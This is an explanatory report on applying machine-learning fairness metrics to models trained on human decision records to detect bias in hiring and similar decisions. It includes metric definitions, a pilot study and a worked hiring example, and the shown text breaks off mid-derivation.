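# Using machine-learning fairness metrics to detect bias in human decisions

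## Human decisions as training labels, and what fairness metrics measure

Fairness metrics are formulas that compare how a decision procedure treats different groups of people. Computer scientists developed most of the current ones to check software, such as programs that rank job applicants or estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, but the metrics may also help detect bias in human decisions. Organisations keep records of the decisions that managers, admissions officers, doctors and judges make, and a model can learn from those records to imitate the decisions. Applying fairness metrics to the model may then provide evidence about the people who decided. In this report, the decision maker is the person or panel under examination, and the probe model is the model trained to imitate their decisions. The quality of the evidence depends on what the probe model learns and what each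 metric measures.

### How a classifier learns from past cases

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as accept and reject. It learns from a table in which each row is one past case. Some columns hold recorded features, which are facts about the case such as years of experience, an exam grade or a blood pressure reading. One column holds the label, the answer the model has to predict. Another often holds a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that defines the groups being checked for bias. Anything a decision-maker noticed but nobody wrote down is unrecorded information, and the model has no access to it.

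From this table a learning algorithm works out a score for each combination of features. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, likens the ideal score to a lookup table, which gives for every combination x the share of cases with a positive label:

s(x) = P(label = 1 | X = x)

No real dataset fills such a table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Algorithms therefore approximate the table. Least squares, for example, picks the score that minimises the sum of squared differences between scores and labels.

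The classifier then turns the probability into a decision by accepting an applicant if s(x) is greater than a threshold t. If a wrongful acceptance is as bad as a wrongful refusal, a threshold of 1/2 is best because it gives the fewest errors. If wrongful acceptances are worse, the threshold should be higher. "Error" here means only that the output differs from the label. If managers hired 70 per cent of the applicants with a certain profile, the ideal score for that profile is 0.7, and a classifier with a threshold of 1/2 accepts all applicants with that profile.

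A model can still distinguish people by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, after that attribute is deleted from the data. Many innocuous features correlate slightly with the attribute, and *Classification* shows that enough of them together can identify a person's group with high accuracy.

### Labels that record events and labels that record judgements

A training label can record an event, such as a borrower repaying a loan, or a judgement, such as a loan officer refusing an application. The same textbook's chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes the two resulting uses of machine learning. A bank that trains a model on repayment histories wants to predict what borrowers will do, while a school that trains a model on teachers' essay grades wants to reproduce what teachers do. Only labels that record judgements, or decision labels, can make a model a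 stand-in for the people who decided, and they are the only labels discussed here.

Some labels that record events also record human decisions. An arrest is an event, but a police officer chose to make it, and police do not arrest everyone they see break the law. The chapter warns that many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target actually reproduce human judgement. It also points out that training on decision labels aims to produce similar decisions, and a model can do this without weighting each criterion as people did. For example, an essay-grading model can agree with teachers by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, although the teachers were reading for logic.

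Decision labels have the practical advantage of being available for every case. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so event labels are missing for everyone it turned away. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the textbook, notes that no labels are missing when a model automates a judgement, which makes it straightforward to compare the model's error rates across groups.

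An error rate computed from decision labels can test a model, but it is not enough to test the people who made the decisions. It counts departures from what they decided, without showing whether they decided correctly. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of fairness testing at Facebook, observes that popular metrics treat the labels as true. It adds that papers on these metrics often acknowledge that the labels might be biased but rarely measure that bias. Measuring it requires reference labels, a trusted set of correct decisions such as an expert panel's.

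### Three meanings of bias

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, complain that researchers use "bias", "fairness" and "discrimination" interchangeably. They keep "discrimination" for the legal concept, which varies between legal systems, and stress that a statistical gap between groups does not by itself establish it. Even without the legal question, a charge of bias against a human decision maker can mean at least three things:

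- **Unequal rates:** members of one group get the favourable decision more often.
- **Unequal treatment:** two people who are alike in every relevant respect get different decisions because they belong to different groups.
- **Unequal error:** the decision maker gets more cases wrong in one group, or gets them wrong in a different direction.

If an employer hires every qualified applicant and nobody else, it makes no errors and treats equally qualified applicants the same, but it still hires a larger share of one group whenever a larger share of that group is qualified. Another employer might choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other while hiring the same share of each. Its hiring rates would then be equal, but its error rates would differ.

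Decision-makers can treat groups unequally even when they are sincerely trying to be accurate. Suppose an employer knows that one group stays in the job for less time on average, but cannot tell from an application who will leave. The most accurate prediction is then lower for every member of that group, including those who would have stayed. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Testing discrimination in practice* contrasts it with taste-based discrimination, in which prejudice leads the employer to pass over good candidates at a cost to the business.

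Decision labels have label bias when their errors differ systematically between groups. The term covers only unequal error, so labels can show a large difference in rates between groups without having label bias.

### The metrics and the yardsticks they need

In the formulas below, A is the sensitive attribute, with groups a and b. D is the decision under test, whether a person or a model made it, and D = 1 is the favourable decision. Y is the correct decision, and Y = 1 means that the person deserved a yes. (Work on credit often codes default as 1, which swaps the meaning of the two kinds of error and causes much confusion.)

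The **selection-rate gap** measures unequal rates. It is the difference between the shares of each group that get the favourable decision, and many authors call it the demographic parity difference:

P(D = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1 | A = b)

The **selection-rate ratio** divides one share by the other:

P(D = 1 | A = b) / P(D = 1 | A = a)

Pessach and Shmueli (2020) connect the ratio to the "80 percent rule" of US employment practice, under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The ratio can still be calculated the same way, but the rule's legal basis is now weak because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that the federal guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law.

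Both the gap and the ratio can be calculated without knowing which decisions were correct, because neither formula includes Y. Grazioso and colleagues recommend this type of metric where true labels are missing or untrustworthy, which is the usual situation with human judgements. However, a gap may have an innocent explanation, so a common refinement compares rates only among people who share a characteristic that can legitimately affect the decision. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) describes how graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall. Within departments, women did as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because women applied more to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The refinement can also hide bias. If an employer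 requires an unnecessary degree to keep one group out, a comparison among degree holders will not reveal it.

The **true positive rate gap** measures one kind of unequal error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deserving people who get the favourable decision, and the gap is the difference between groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

A gap of zero goes by the name of equal opportunity. **Equalized odds** is stricter. It also demands equal false positive rates (FPR), the shares of undeserving people who get a yes:

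P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Fairness metrics that compare a model's predictions with a label Y are unreliable when Y is biased. For example, if Y is an unfair loan officer's decisions, a model that copies the officer perfectly will have a true positive rate of 100 per cent in every group, so there will be no gap between groups.

**Predictive parity** reverses the condition. Among the people who got a yes, the same share should have deserved it in each group:

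P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

It also needs a standard to judge decisions against, but only for the accepted cases. This makes it attractive in settings such as lending, where outcomes become known only after acceptance.

**Individual fairness** is the closest to unequal treatment. For any two cases i and j that are nearly alike, the chance of a favourable decision should be nearly the same:

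|P(D = 1 | case i) − P(D = 1 | case j)| ≤ ε whenever d(i, j) ≈ 0

Here d is a measure of the distance between two cases, and ε is a small tolerance. This doesn't require a list of correct decisions, but someone has to choose d, and so decide which differences between people matter. Grazioso and colleagues trace the difficulty to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone decides what counts as alike. The flip test avoids most of the problem by changing only the sensitive attribute in a case and checking whether a model's output changes.

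Individual fairness can also conflict with equal selection rates. Pessach and Shmueli point out that to close a selection-rate gap, a decision maker may have to treat two similar people differently because of their groups.

### Base rates

Much of the disagreement between the metrics comes from base rates. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members for whom the favourable decision is correct, P(Y = 1 | A = a). Its selection rate follows from p and the two rates in equalized odds:

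selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

A decision maker who accepts 80 per cent of the deserving and 20 per cent of the undeserving in both groups would satisfy equalized odds, and 80 per cent of the decisions in each group would be correct. If the base rates of deserving people are 50 and 20 per cent, the selection rates are 50 and 32 per cent, a gap of 18 points. Better judgement would widen the gap, and a decision maker who accepted all of the deserving and none of the undeserving would produce a gap of 30 points.

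A decision maker can be equally accurate for two groups and still select them at different rates, even when their base rates are the same, because overall accuracy counts wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals alike. Suppose half of the men and half of the women should be accepted, and the decision maker gets 10 per cent of cases wrong in each group. If every mistake about men is a wrongful acceptance and every mistake about women is a wrongful refusal, the decision maker accepts 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women.

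Predictive parity and equalized odds also conflict when base rates differ. Suppose the decision maker again accepts 80 per cent of deserving people and 20 per cent of undeserving people in both groups, and the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent. Then 80 per cent of the people accepted in the first group deserved it, against 50 per cent in the second. *Classification* proves that, in general, the two conditions cannot both hold if base rates differ and the decision maker wrongly accepts anyone.

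This was the central issue in the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica showed in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk score. The developer preferred a different measure, predictive parity, which requires a given score to imply the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and the scores met that standard. Both sides could appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike, because it does not specify whether like cases are defendants who later behave the same way or defendants with the same score.

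A person who uses the available evidence as well as possible will generally still have unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups. An error gap therefore does not prove prejudice, even when it is measured against perfect reference labels. The gap still matters because it shows which group the mistakes harm more.

A difference in base rates does not always justify a disparity in decisions. The difference may come from earlier unfairness, such as worse schools, or from a flawed measure of what people deserve. If the records contain only decision labels, the base rates are unknown. The share of women a panel accepted is its selection rate for women, and using that as the share who deserved acceptance assumes that the panel was right.

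## The case for testing a trained model in place of the people who decided

The argument for examining a probe model has four steps:

1. It is hard to test people for bias directly.
2. A model trained on people's decisions inherits the pattern in those decisions, including any bias.
3. A model is cheap to test, and anyone who has it can test it as often as they like.
4. So if the probe model is biased, that is evidence that the people it imitates were biased too.

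Yu and Xi (2021), in the first version of *Testing Relative Fairness in Human Decisions with Machine Learning*, turned these four steps into a procedure and tried it out. Few other writers defend all four. Lawyers and economists have argued for the first and third, mostly with a different kind of algorithm in mind, and psychologists have run experiments relevant to the first two.

### People as witnesses to their own decisions

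*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to distrust a manager's explanation for rejecting someone. The manager may lie, or may sincerely not know the reason, because many choices happen automatically and people construct reasons for them afterwards. In *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, Logg (2019) gives the example of a manager who looks for "team players" but may struggle to say what in a résumé or an interview marks one. She also cites research in which each extra inch of height went with another $789 a year in salary, after controlling for gender and age, though it is unlikely that many managers meant to pay for height.

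Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that a manager may rate two identical résumés differently because of the time of day, the order of reading, or tiredness. One odd decision is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a manager can't decide the same case a hundred times with a fresh mind.

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments, with more than 6,000 participants in total, on how readily people recognise bias in their own decisions. In the first, described in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, participants looked at invented Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host's name chosen to sound distinctively African American or white. They rated how likely they were to rent each one. The researchers then explained that a host's race might bias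 such ratings, showed each participant a set of them, and asked how likely it was, on a scale from 1 to 7, that bias had influenced that set.

Some participants saw their own ratings and knew they were their own. Others saw their own ratings, but the researchers told them that an algorithm or another person had produced them. A fourth group saw the output of a real algorithm based on their preferences. Participants saw more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm or another person than in ratings they knew were their own. The same pattern held for gender, age and attractiveness in further experiments, which used ratings of drivers as well as Airbnb hosts.

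Morewedge's summary, Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, reports that the difference persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus by matching the bias judgement of another participant who had seen the same decisions. It also appeared among participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group. It did not appear for a defensible influence such as star ratings, which participants recognised equally well in their own decisions and in an algorithm's. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They made more corrections when they thought the ratings were an algorithm's, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result.

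These experiments are good evidence for the first step of the argument. Where the ratings were identical, only the supposed source can explain why people saw more bias in one set than in the other, so people's reports about their own bias are unreliable. The experiments are weaker evidence for the later steps, because they measured how much bias people perceived, and the researchers had told participants which bias to look for. The effect also did not require a trained model, since people's own ratings produced it when attributed to a false source. Morewedge told Advanced Science News, in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, that the work was at an early stage, and suggested using algorithms in training to give people a more realistic idea of how biased they are.

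### How a model inherits a pattern

The second step follows because a classifier's scores reflect past acceptance rates. Suppose that, among applicants with the same exam grade and amount of experience, a panel accepted 70 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. A model with sex among its features and enough data will learn scores of about 0.7 for these men and 0.5 for these women, although nobody programmed it to prefer men.

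The model learns what people did, which can differ from what they wanted to do. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) treat this as a fault in algorithms meant to serve their users, because these algorithms infer preferences from behaviour and get them wrong when psychological biases affect that behaviour. In a probe model this is an advantage, since the purpose is to find out how people behaved.

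A laboratory study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, shows that an algorithm can inherit bias from the people whose choices it is trained on. The researchers made some subjects choose quickly, and these subjects favoured their own group more strongly. A recommender algorithm showed more bias against the other group when it was trained on the rushed subjects' choices. The bias was also easier to detect in the algorithm than in the subjects' own responses.

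According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey of the field, there is overwhelming evidence that algorithms can inherit human bias. But Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, uses a theoretical model to show that an algorithm can also remove biases in its training data under certain conditions.

Psychologists were building models of human judges decades before anyone wrote about algorithmic fairness. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study of clinicians who had used the scores from a personality test to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted a linear equation that predicted the clinician's judgements from the scores:

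predicted judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a test score and each b is the weight the clinician appeared to give it. When Goldberg compared the judgements with the patients' actual diagnoses, the equations were on average slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. In 1971 Robyn Dawes applied the same approach to the University of Oregon committee that admitted psychology graduate students, using facts such as test scores and college grades.

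A model of a clinician's judgement can outperform the clinician because it is consistent. The clinician's judgement combines a stable policy with random error from tiredness, distraction and mood, and the equation keeps the policy while dropping most of the error. Logg gives the same explanation for why even a simple regression often beats experts. Goldberg and Dawes wanted to improve decisions, but their reasoning also supports the use of probe models. If a panel regularly marks women down, that habit is part of its policy, and averaging over many decisions makes it easier to see. This could be why the recommender in the laboratory study showed bias more clearly than the people did, though the algorithm might also have exaggerated the bias.

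Logg applies the idea to whole organisations. Her main example is a recruiting model that Amazon developed and then abandoned because it favoured men. (St George's, a London medical school, had a similar experience with an admissions program in the 1980s.) Logg thinks that people who blamed the algorithm missed the point, and compares them to someone who blames a mirror for showing a bruise. Amazon had used 500 models to find which résumé cues predicted success, which it defined as getting hired. Words such as "executed" and "captured" were associated with getting hired, and most of the applicants who used them were men. Logg concludes that the language probably influenced hiring managers without their noticing, or that they took it as a sign of confidence and gave confidence too much weight. Amazon could remove such words from résumés before managers read them.

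This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the models showed only that the words were correlated with the hiring decisions. The managers might have been responding to something else about the same applicants, such as their experience or their sex. Morewedge goes further than Logg and, in Boston University's article, attributes any gender bias in the algorithm to biased managers. The article notes that women made up 39 per cent of Amazon's workforce at the time. That figure alone cannot support his claim, because it doesn't account for how many women applied or how well qualified they were.

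### Algorithms in use and models of people

The phrase "discrimination detectors" comes from *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), which is about algorithms that organisations use to make decisions rather than probe models. The paper argues that discrimination is very hard to detect when people decide. Algorithms as currently applied can make discrimination more likely, but building one requires people to be far more specific than they usually are about their own decisions, and an investigator can examine what they specified. With the right legal and regulatory changes, algorithms could therefore make discrimination easier to detect and prevent.

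The longer 2019 paper by the same four authors distinguishes two algorithms. The "trainer" takes past data and an objective, such as finding the salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, and produces a "screener", which scores each new applicant. An investigator can check which data the trainer received, which outcome its builders told it to predict, and which features they made available. The investigator can also change a feature of any applicant and see whether the screener's decision changes. None of this requires reading the code, which would not reveal what the algorithm does. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that these checks make it possible to trace a disparity to a particular design choice, or to disadvantages that arose outside the decision process, such as worse schools.

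These checks mainly expose the algorithm's builders, who choose the objective, the features and the training sample. The 2019 paper calls the builders the "Achilles' heel" of all algorithms. It also warns that past discrimination can contaminate training data, as when a model learns from arrest records, but it does not propose training a model on decisions to judge the people who made them.

One example in the paper does concern the people behind the data. In it, racially biased teachers write weaker recommendation letters for some college applicants. An algorithm with access to race can detect that students from one group get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust for this. But the evidence of the teachers' bias is the gap between the letters and the later grades, and a model trained only to imitate the teachers would have no grades to compare the letters with.

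The work of Kleinberg and colleagues therefore supports the first and third steps of the argument for probe models but does not settle the fourth. The third step applies more readily to probe models than to most algorithms in use. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the benefits of algorithms depend on laws requiring companies to store an algorithm's components and make them available for examination. Whoever builds a probe model already has those components and needs only the decision records.

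Kim and Eisler make a similar case from US law. They call human cognition "the original black box" and argue that algorithms are easier to test because they apply the same criteria to every case, anyone can rerun them under controlled conditions, and each is a single fixed process. The last property matters because a plaintiff who challenges unequal results must identify the particular practice that caused them. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that about 1.5 million claims could not proceed together because leaving decisions to individual managers was not a uniform enough practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a federal court described a company's AI screening system as a "unified policy".

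A probe model applies a single rule even if the people whose decisions it was trained on did not. A model trained on the decisions of thousands of Wal-Mart managers, for example, would apply one rule to every employee, but that rule would be an average that perhaps no manager followed. If the model disadvantaged women, the cause might be a slight bias in most managers or a severe bias in a few.

### The 2021 pilot study

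By 2021 computer scientists had paid little attention to fairness in human decisions. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) had already noted the lack of machine-learning methods for addressing it. The paper proposed assigning cases to decision makers so that the decisions as a whole would be accurate and fair, and tried this on judges' decisions to jail or release defendants. Yu and Xi instead wanted to find out whether the decisions in a set of records were unfair.

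To check whether a method can detect bias, it helps to know in advance where the bias is. Yu and Xi therefore started from datasets whose labels recorded true outcomes, treated those labels as fair, and added the unfairness themselves. Four datasets were tables, covering income in a US census, reoffending (the COMPAS data), responses to a bank's marketing, and heart disease. The fifth, UTKFace, consisted of photographs of faces. The procedure had four stages:

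1. Alter the training labels so that they favour one group, at one of four strengths from 0.1 to 0.4.
2. Balance the training data with a technique called FairBalanceClass, which is meant to bring the fairness metrics close to zero when the labels are fair.
3. Train a classifier on the result.
4. Measure the classifier's true positive rate gap on separate test data with unaltered labels, along with the average of its true positive and false positive rate gaps. If either figure is at least 5 percentage points in size, declare the training labels unfair.

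Yu and Xi repeated this with 30 random splits of the data, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, and reported the median in their tables. The table below gives the median true positive rate gap, in percentage points, for one favoured group in each dataset. A positive number means the classifier favoured that group.

| Dataset | Group favoured | No bias added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
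|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Women | −3 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| COMPAS | Women | −1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Bank marketing | Younger people | −4 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Heart disease | Younger people | −3 | 4 | 7 | 17 | 18 |
| UTKFace | White people | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Yu and Xi conclude that their method can detect whether someone has added unfair labels, which group the labels favour, and how strongly. The first two conclusions are well supported when the added bias is strong. Every gap in the table is under 5 points without added bias and well over 5 points at the highest strength. The gap changed sign when the labels favoured the opposite group. In the census data, labels favouring men produced gaps of −15 to −19. Labels favouring women and non-white people at once produced gaps by both sex and race.

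The evidence that the method can measure the degree of bias is weaker. In the census data, quadrupling the strength of the bias widened the gap only from 22 to 24 points, so the size of a gap does not reliably indicate how biased the labels are. The method could also miss weak bias, as Yu and Xi acknowledge. In the face data, labels that favoured Black people at strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 produced gaps of only 2 and 3 points.

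False alarms are a problem in small datasets. In the heart disease data with no bias added, the middle half of the 30 results spanned 12 points. The range that counts as fair, from −5 to 5, is 10 points wide, so at least a quarter of the runs must have reached the threshold for unfairness even though the labels were fair. Someone with a single set of real records might get any of these results.

The balancing in the second stage is essential. When Yu and Xi skipped it and trained a classifier on the true census incomes, the classifier's true positive rate was 45 points higher for men than for women. In the COMPAS data, the gaps were 21 points for sex and 20 for race. These gaps did not require human bias in the labels. In the census data, for example, fewer women than men have high incomes, so the base rates differ.

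This result shows what the fourth step of the argument requires. A gap in the probe model is evidence of human bias only if such a gap is more likely when the people are biased than when they are not:

P(gap in model | people biased) / P(gap in model | people not biased) > 1

If a classifier trained on accurate labels would usually show the gap too, the ratio is close to 1 and the gap is almost no evidence of bias. Balancing the data is meant to make the gap rare when the labels are fair. This worked reasonably well in the pilot study, but Yu and Xi could check that only because they had the true outcomes.

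Yu and Xi acknowledge that their two metrics require test data with perfectly fair labels, which records of human decisions do not supply. None of the labels in their study came from human decisions, and they describe their way of adding unfairness as very naive. The pilot therefore shows that bias added to labels can reappear measurably in a model, but it leaves open whether the method would work on a real panel's decisions. Yu and Xi later stopped looking for an absolute standard of fairness. *Differential Parity*, which they wrote with Shetty, compares sets of decisions with each other instead.

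### What a model adds to counting or regression

Logg recommends algorithms partly because they can pool decisions that a department makes only rarely. In her example, a department that hires two people a year may take a while to notice that only one of its ten members is a woman. A simple count in a spreadsheet would also reveal this, so a reader might wonder why a trained model is necessary.

Counting the recorded decisions is the better way to measure the selection-rate gap. On its training data, a least-squares model with an indicator for each group gives each group an average score equal to that group's acceptance rate, so the gap between the average scores is the gap already in the records. Turning the scores into decisions can distort that gap. If every man has a score of 0.55 and every woman has a score of 0.45, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 accepts all the men and none of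 the women, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

Counting becomes difficult when the aim is to compare people who are alike. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million possible profiles, so a file of 5,000 decisions will contain few pairs of a man and a woman who match on everything. The traditional solution is a regression such as

log-odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + γA

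where each x is a recorded feature and γ measures how much the sensitive attribute changes the odds when the features stay the same. This is already a small probe model. A flip test on it only reports γ in another form, and the regression comes with standard methods for judging whether γ could be due to chance. For a modest table with a few well-understood features, there is little reason to use anything more complicated.

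A more flexible model is useful when bias depends on combinations of features. Suppose a panel treats men and women alike unless they have taken a career break, in which case it accepts 50 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. If a tenth of each sex has taken a break, the average difference across all applicants is only 3 points. A regression with one coefficient for sex would average over applicants with and without breaks, which could make the bias look trivial. It could find the 30-point difference only if the analyst thought to add a term for women with career breaks. A flexible model with enough data could learn the difference without that term, and flip tests would show which applicants it affects.

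Making the model more flexible does not settle which features should count. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual studies for trying to isolate the effect of race itself, because decisions that ignore race can still put one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Their paper, *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, proposes risk-adjusted regression, which looks for disparities between people who are similarly qualified, whether a person or a machine made the decisions. The same criticism applies to probe models. If an employer requires an unnecessary degree that few women have, a flip test that changes only the applicant's sex will not detect the disadvantage to women.

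A model can also predict what a decision maker would have decided in cases they never saw. If two recruiters screened different applicants, their acceptance rates may differ because one had stronger applicants. A model trained on the first recruiter's decisions can estimate how that recruiter would have judged the second recruiter's applicants. The estimate is more reliable if the two sets of applicants are similar. A regression can also produce this estimate, but counting each recruiter's decisions cannot.

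An analyst can ask a trained model a practically unlimited number of questions. Kim and Eisler cite a study in which language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés, far more than any hiring panel could read for an experiment. But if the model was trained on 500 decisions, its answers are still based on only those 500, even after a million questions. The answers will also be perfectly repeatable, which can make them look more certain than they are. To measure that uncertainty, the analyst has to retrain the model on different samples of the records, as Yu and Xi did with their 30 divisions of the data.

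Testing a trained model has its clearest advantage over counting and ordinary regression with text and images, which do not arrive as a list of features. Amazon's models found telling words in résumés that nobody had singled out beforehand, and for the face data Yu and Xi used VGG16, a neural network that works directly on photographs. However, the results are no easier to interpret. Yu and Xi describe research in which annotators were more likely to label a social media post as hate speech if it was in African American English, and models trained on their labels had the same tendency. Either the annotators were biased against the dialect or those posts were more often offensive, and Yu and Xi point out that nobody can tell which without the correct labels.

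## How the metrics are applied to the model, with a worked example

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. A hiring panel decides as follows:

| Applicants | Number | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Unqualified men | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Qualified women | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Unqualified women | 500 | 50 | 10% |

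The panel accepts 50 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women, a selection-rate gap of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 0.70. Any useful test should detect bias here, because the panel treats equally qualified men and women differently and rejects 200 qualified women but only 100 qualified men.

An analyst with only the panel's records would not know who is qualified. Assume that the records include the result of a skills test, which every qualified applicant passed and every unqualified applicant failed, but that the analyst doesn't know the test is such a perfect guide. To examine the panel through a probe model, the analyst takes seven steps:

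1. Choose the decisions and the recorded features.
2. Decide whether the sensitive attribute will be an input to the model.
3. Train the model on part of the records.
4. Check its accuracy on the remaining cases, separately for each group.
5. Compute the fairness metrics.
6. Estimate how uncertain the results are.
7. Interpret them.

### Preparing and checking the model

The decisions should all be about the same question, such as whether to hire someone for one kind of job. The features should be facts the panel could see before it decided. If the analyst includes a "suitability" rating that the panel recorded after deciding, the model can predict the decisions from the rating alone, and any bias in the rating will look like a legitimate reason.

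The second step can determine the result. If the analyst leaves out sex, the model can only distinguish applicants who passed the test from those who failed. The panel accepted 700 of the 1,000 who passed and 150 of the 1,000 who failed, so the model gives those groups scores of 0.70 and 0.15, regardless of sex. Men and women then both average 0.425, so the gap disappears even though the panel's decisions are just as biased.

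In real records, the other features usually help predict the missing attribute, which brings back part of the gap. To measure this effect, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changed positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the training data, trained models without the sensitive attribute, and tested them on unaltered labels. They also scored how well the remaining features predicted the attribute, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). In a set of chest X-rays, the images predicted the patient's sex almost perfectly (0.998), and changing all of the women's positive labels raised the true positive rate gap from 1 point to 48. In US employment data, the features predicted race less well (0.68), and the same change raised the gap only from 5 points to 9.

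The analyst should normally include sex as an input to the probe model. A company might leave it out of a model that will make real decisions, but the probe model will never be used that way. Without sex as an input, a small gap could mean either that the panel was fair or that the model could not tell the groups apart.

With sex included and enough data, the model learns the panel's four acceptance rates as its scores: 0.8 for men who passed, 0.2 for men who failed, 0.6 for women who passed and 0.1 for women who failed. On new cases, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will match the panel's decisions for about 80 per cent of the men and 75 per cent of the women. No model using only these two features could match them more often, because the panel gives different answers to applicants with identical records.

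Accuracy can overstate how well a model fits. A model that predicted rejection for every woman would match the panel's decisions for 65 per cent of them, so 75 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it seems. The analyst should therefore also compare each group's average score with its acceptance rate. In the example they match, at 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women. If they differed widely for one group, a gap in the metrics might be due to a badly fitted model.

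### Average scores and thresholds

The average scores show the panel's 15-point gap, but fairness metrics usually compare yes-or-no decisions, so the analyst has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts everyone who passed the test and nobody who failed. It therefore accepts 50 per cent of each sex, and its yes-or-no decisions show no gap.

The threshold hides the bias because the panel accepted most qualified women, though a smaller share of them than of qualified men. A classifier keeps only the majority decision for each kind of applicant, which here is the same for both sexes. This consistency made Goldberg's equations more accurate than the clinicians they modeled, but a model that removes people's mistakes also removes any bias that affects only how often they make them.

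A threshold can also exaggerate bias. Suppose the panel accepts 45 per cent of qualified women instead of 60 per cent, and nothing else changes. Its selection rate for women falls to 27.5 per cent, so its gap is 22.5 points. The model now gives qualified women a score of 0.45, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so it accepts no women and its gap is 50 points. If the panel's acceptance rate for qualified women fell from 51 to 49 per cent, the panel's gap would widen from 19.5 to 20.5 points and the model's from 0 to 50.

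Choosing a different threshold does not solve the problem. In the original example, where the panel's gap is 15 points, the results are:

| Threshold | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

No threshold gives a gap of 15 points. An analyst can avoid the distortion by comparing average scores, or by having the model accept each applicant with a probability equal to their score, which gives selection rates of about 50 and 35 per cent. Records with many features produce a wider spread of scores, so the jumps are smaller, but the model's gap can still be larger or smaller than the panel's.

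A model's predictions can be more biased than its training data, as in the example with a 22.5-point gap in the data and a 50-point gap in the model. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, call this unlikely. They compared the selection-rate gap and ratio in the training labels with the same metrics in the trained model, across 1,600 runs with four kinds of model. When they trained on smaller samples, whose label gaps varied from run to run, the two sets of metrics mostly rose and fell together. With larger samples, the correlation weakened. They suggest that models trained on more data can overcome some of the bias in it. But larger samples from the same dataset also overlap more, so the gap in the labels hardly varied, which would weaken the correlation by itself.

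### Why a logistic regression repeats the count

The earlier point about least squares, that the gap in average scores is the gap already in the records, also holds for logistic regression, which gives applicant i the score

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zᵢ)), where zᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βₖxᵢₖ + γAᵢ

Here β₀ is the intercept, and the group indicator A is 1 for women and 0 for men. Let yᵢ be 1 if the panel accepted the applicant and 0 if it did not. Training finds the coefficients that minimise the loss

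L = −Σ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

At the minimum, the slope of L with respect to each coefficient is zero. For the intercept and the group indicator, this gives two equations:

- Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, summed over everyone
- Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, summed over the women only

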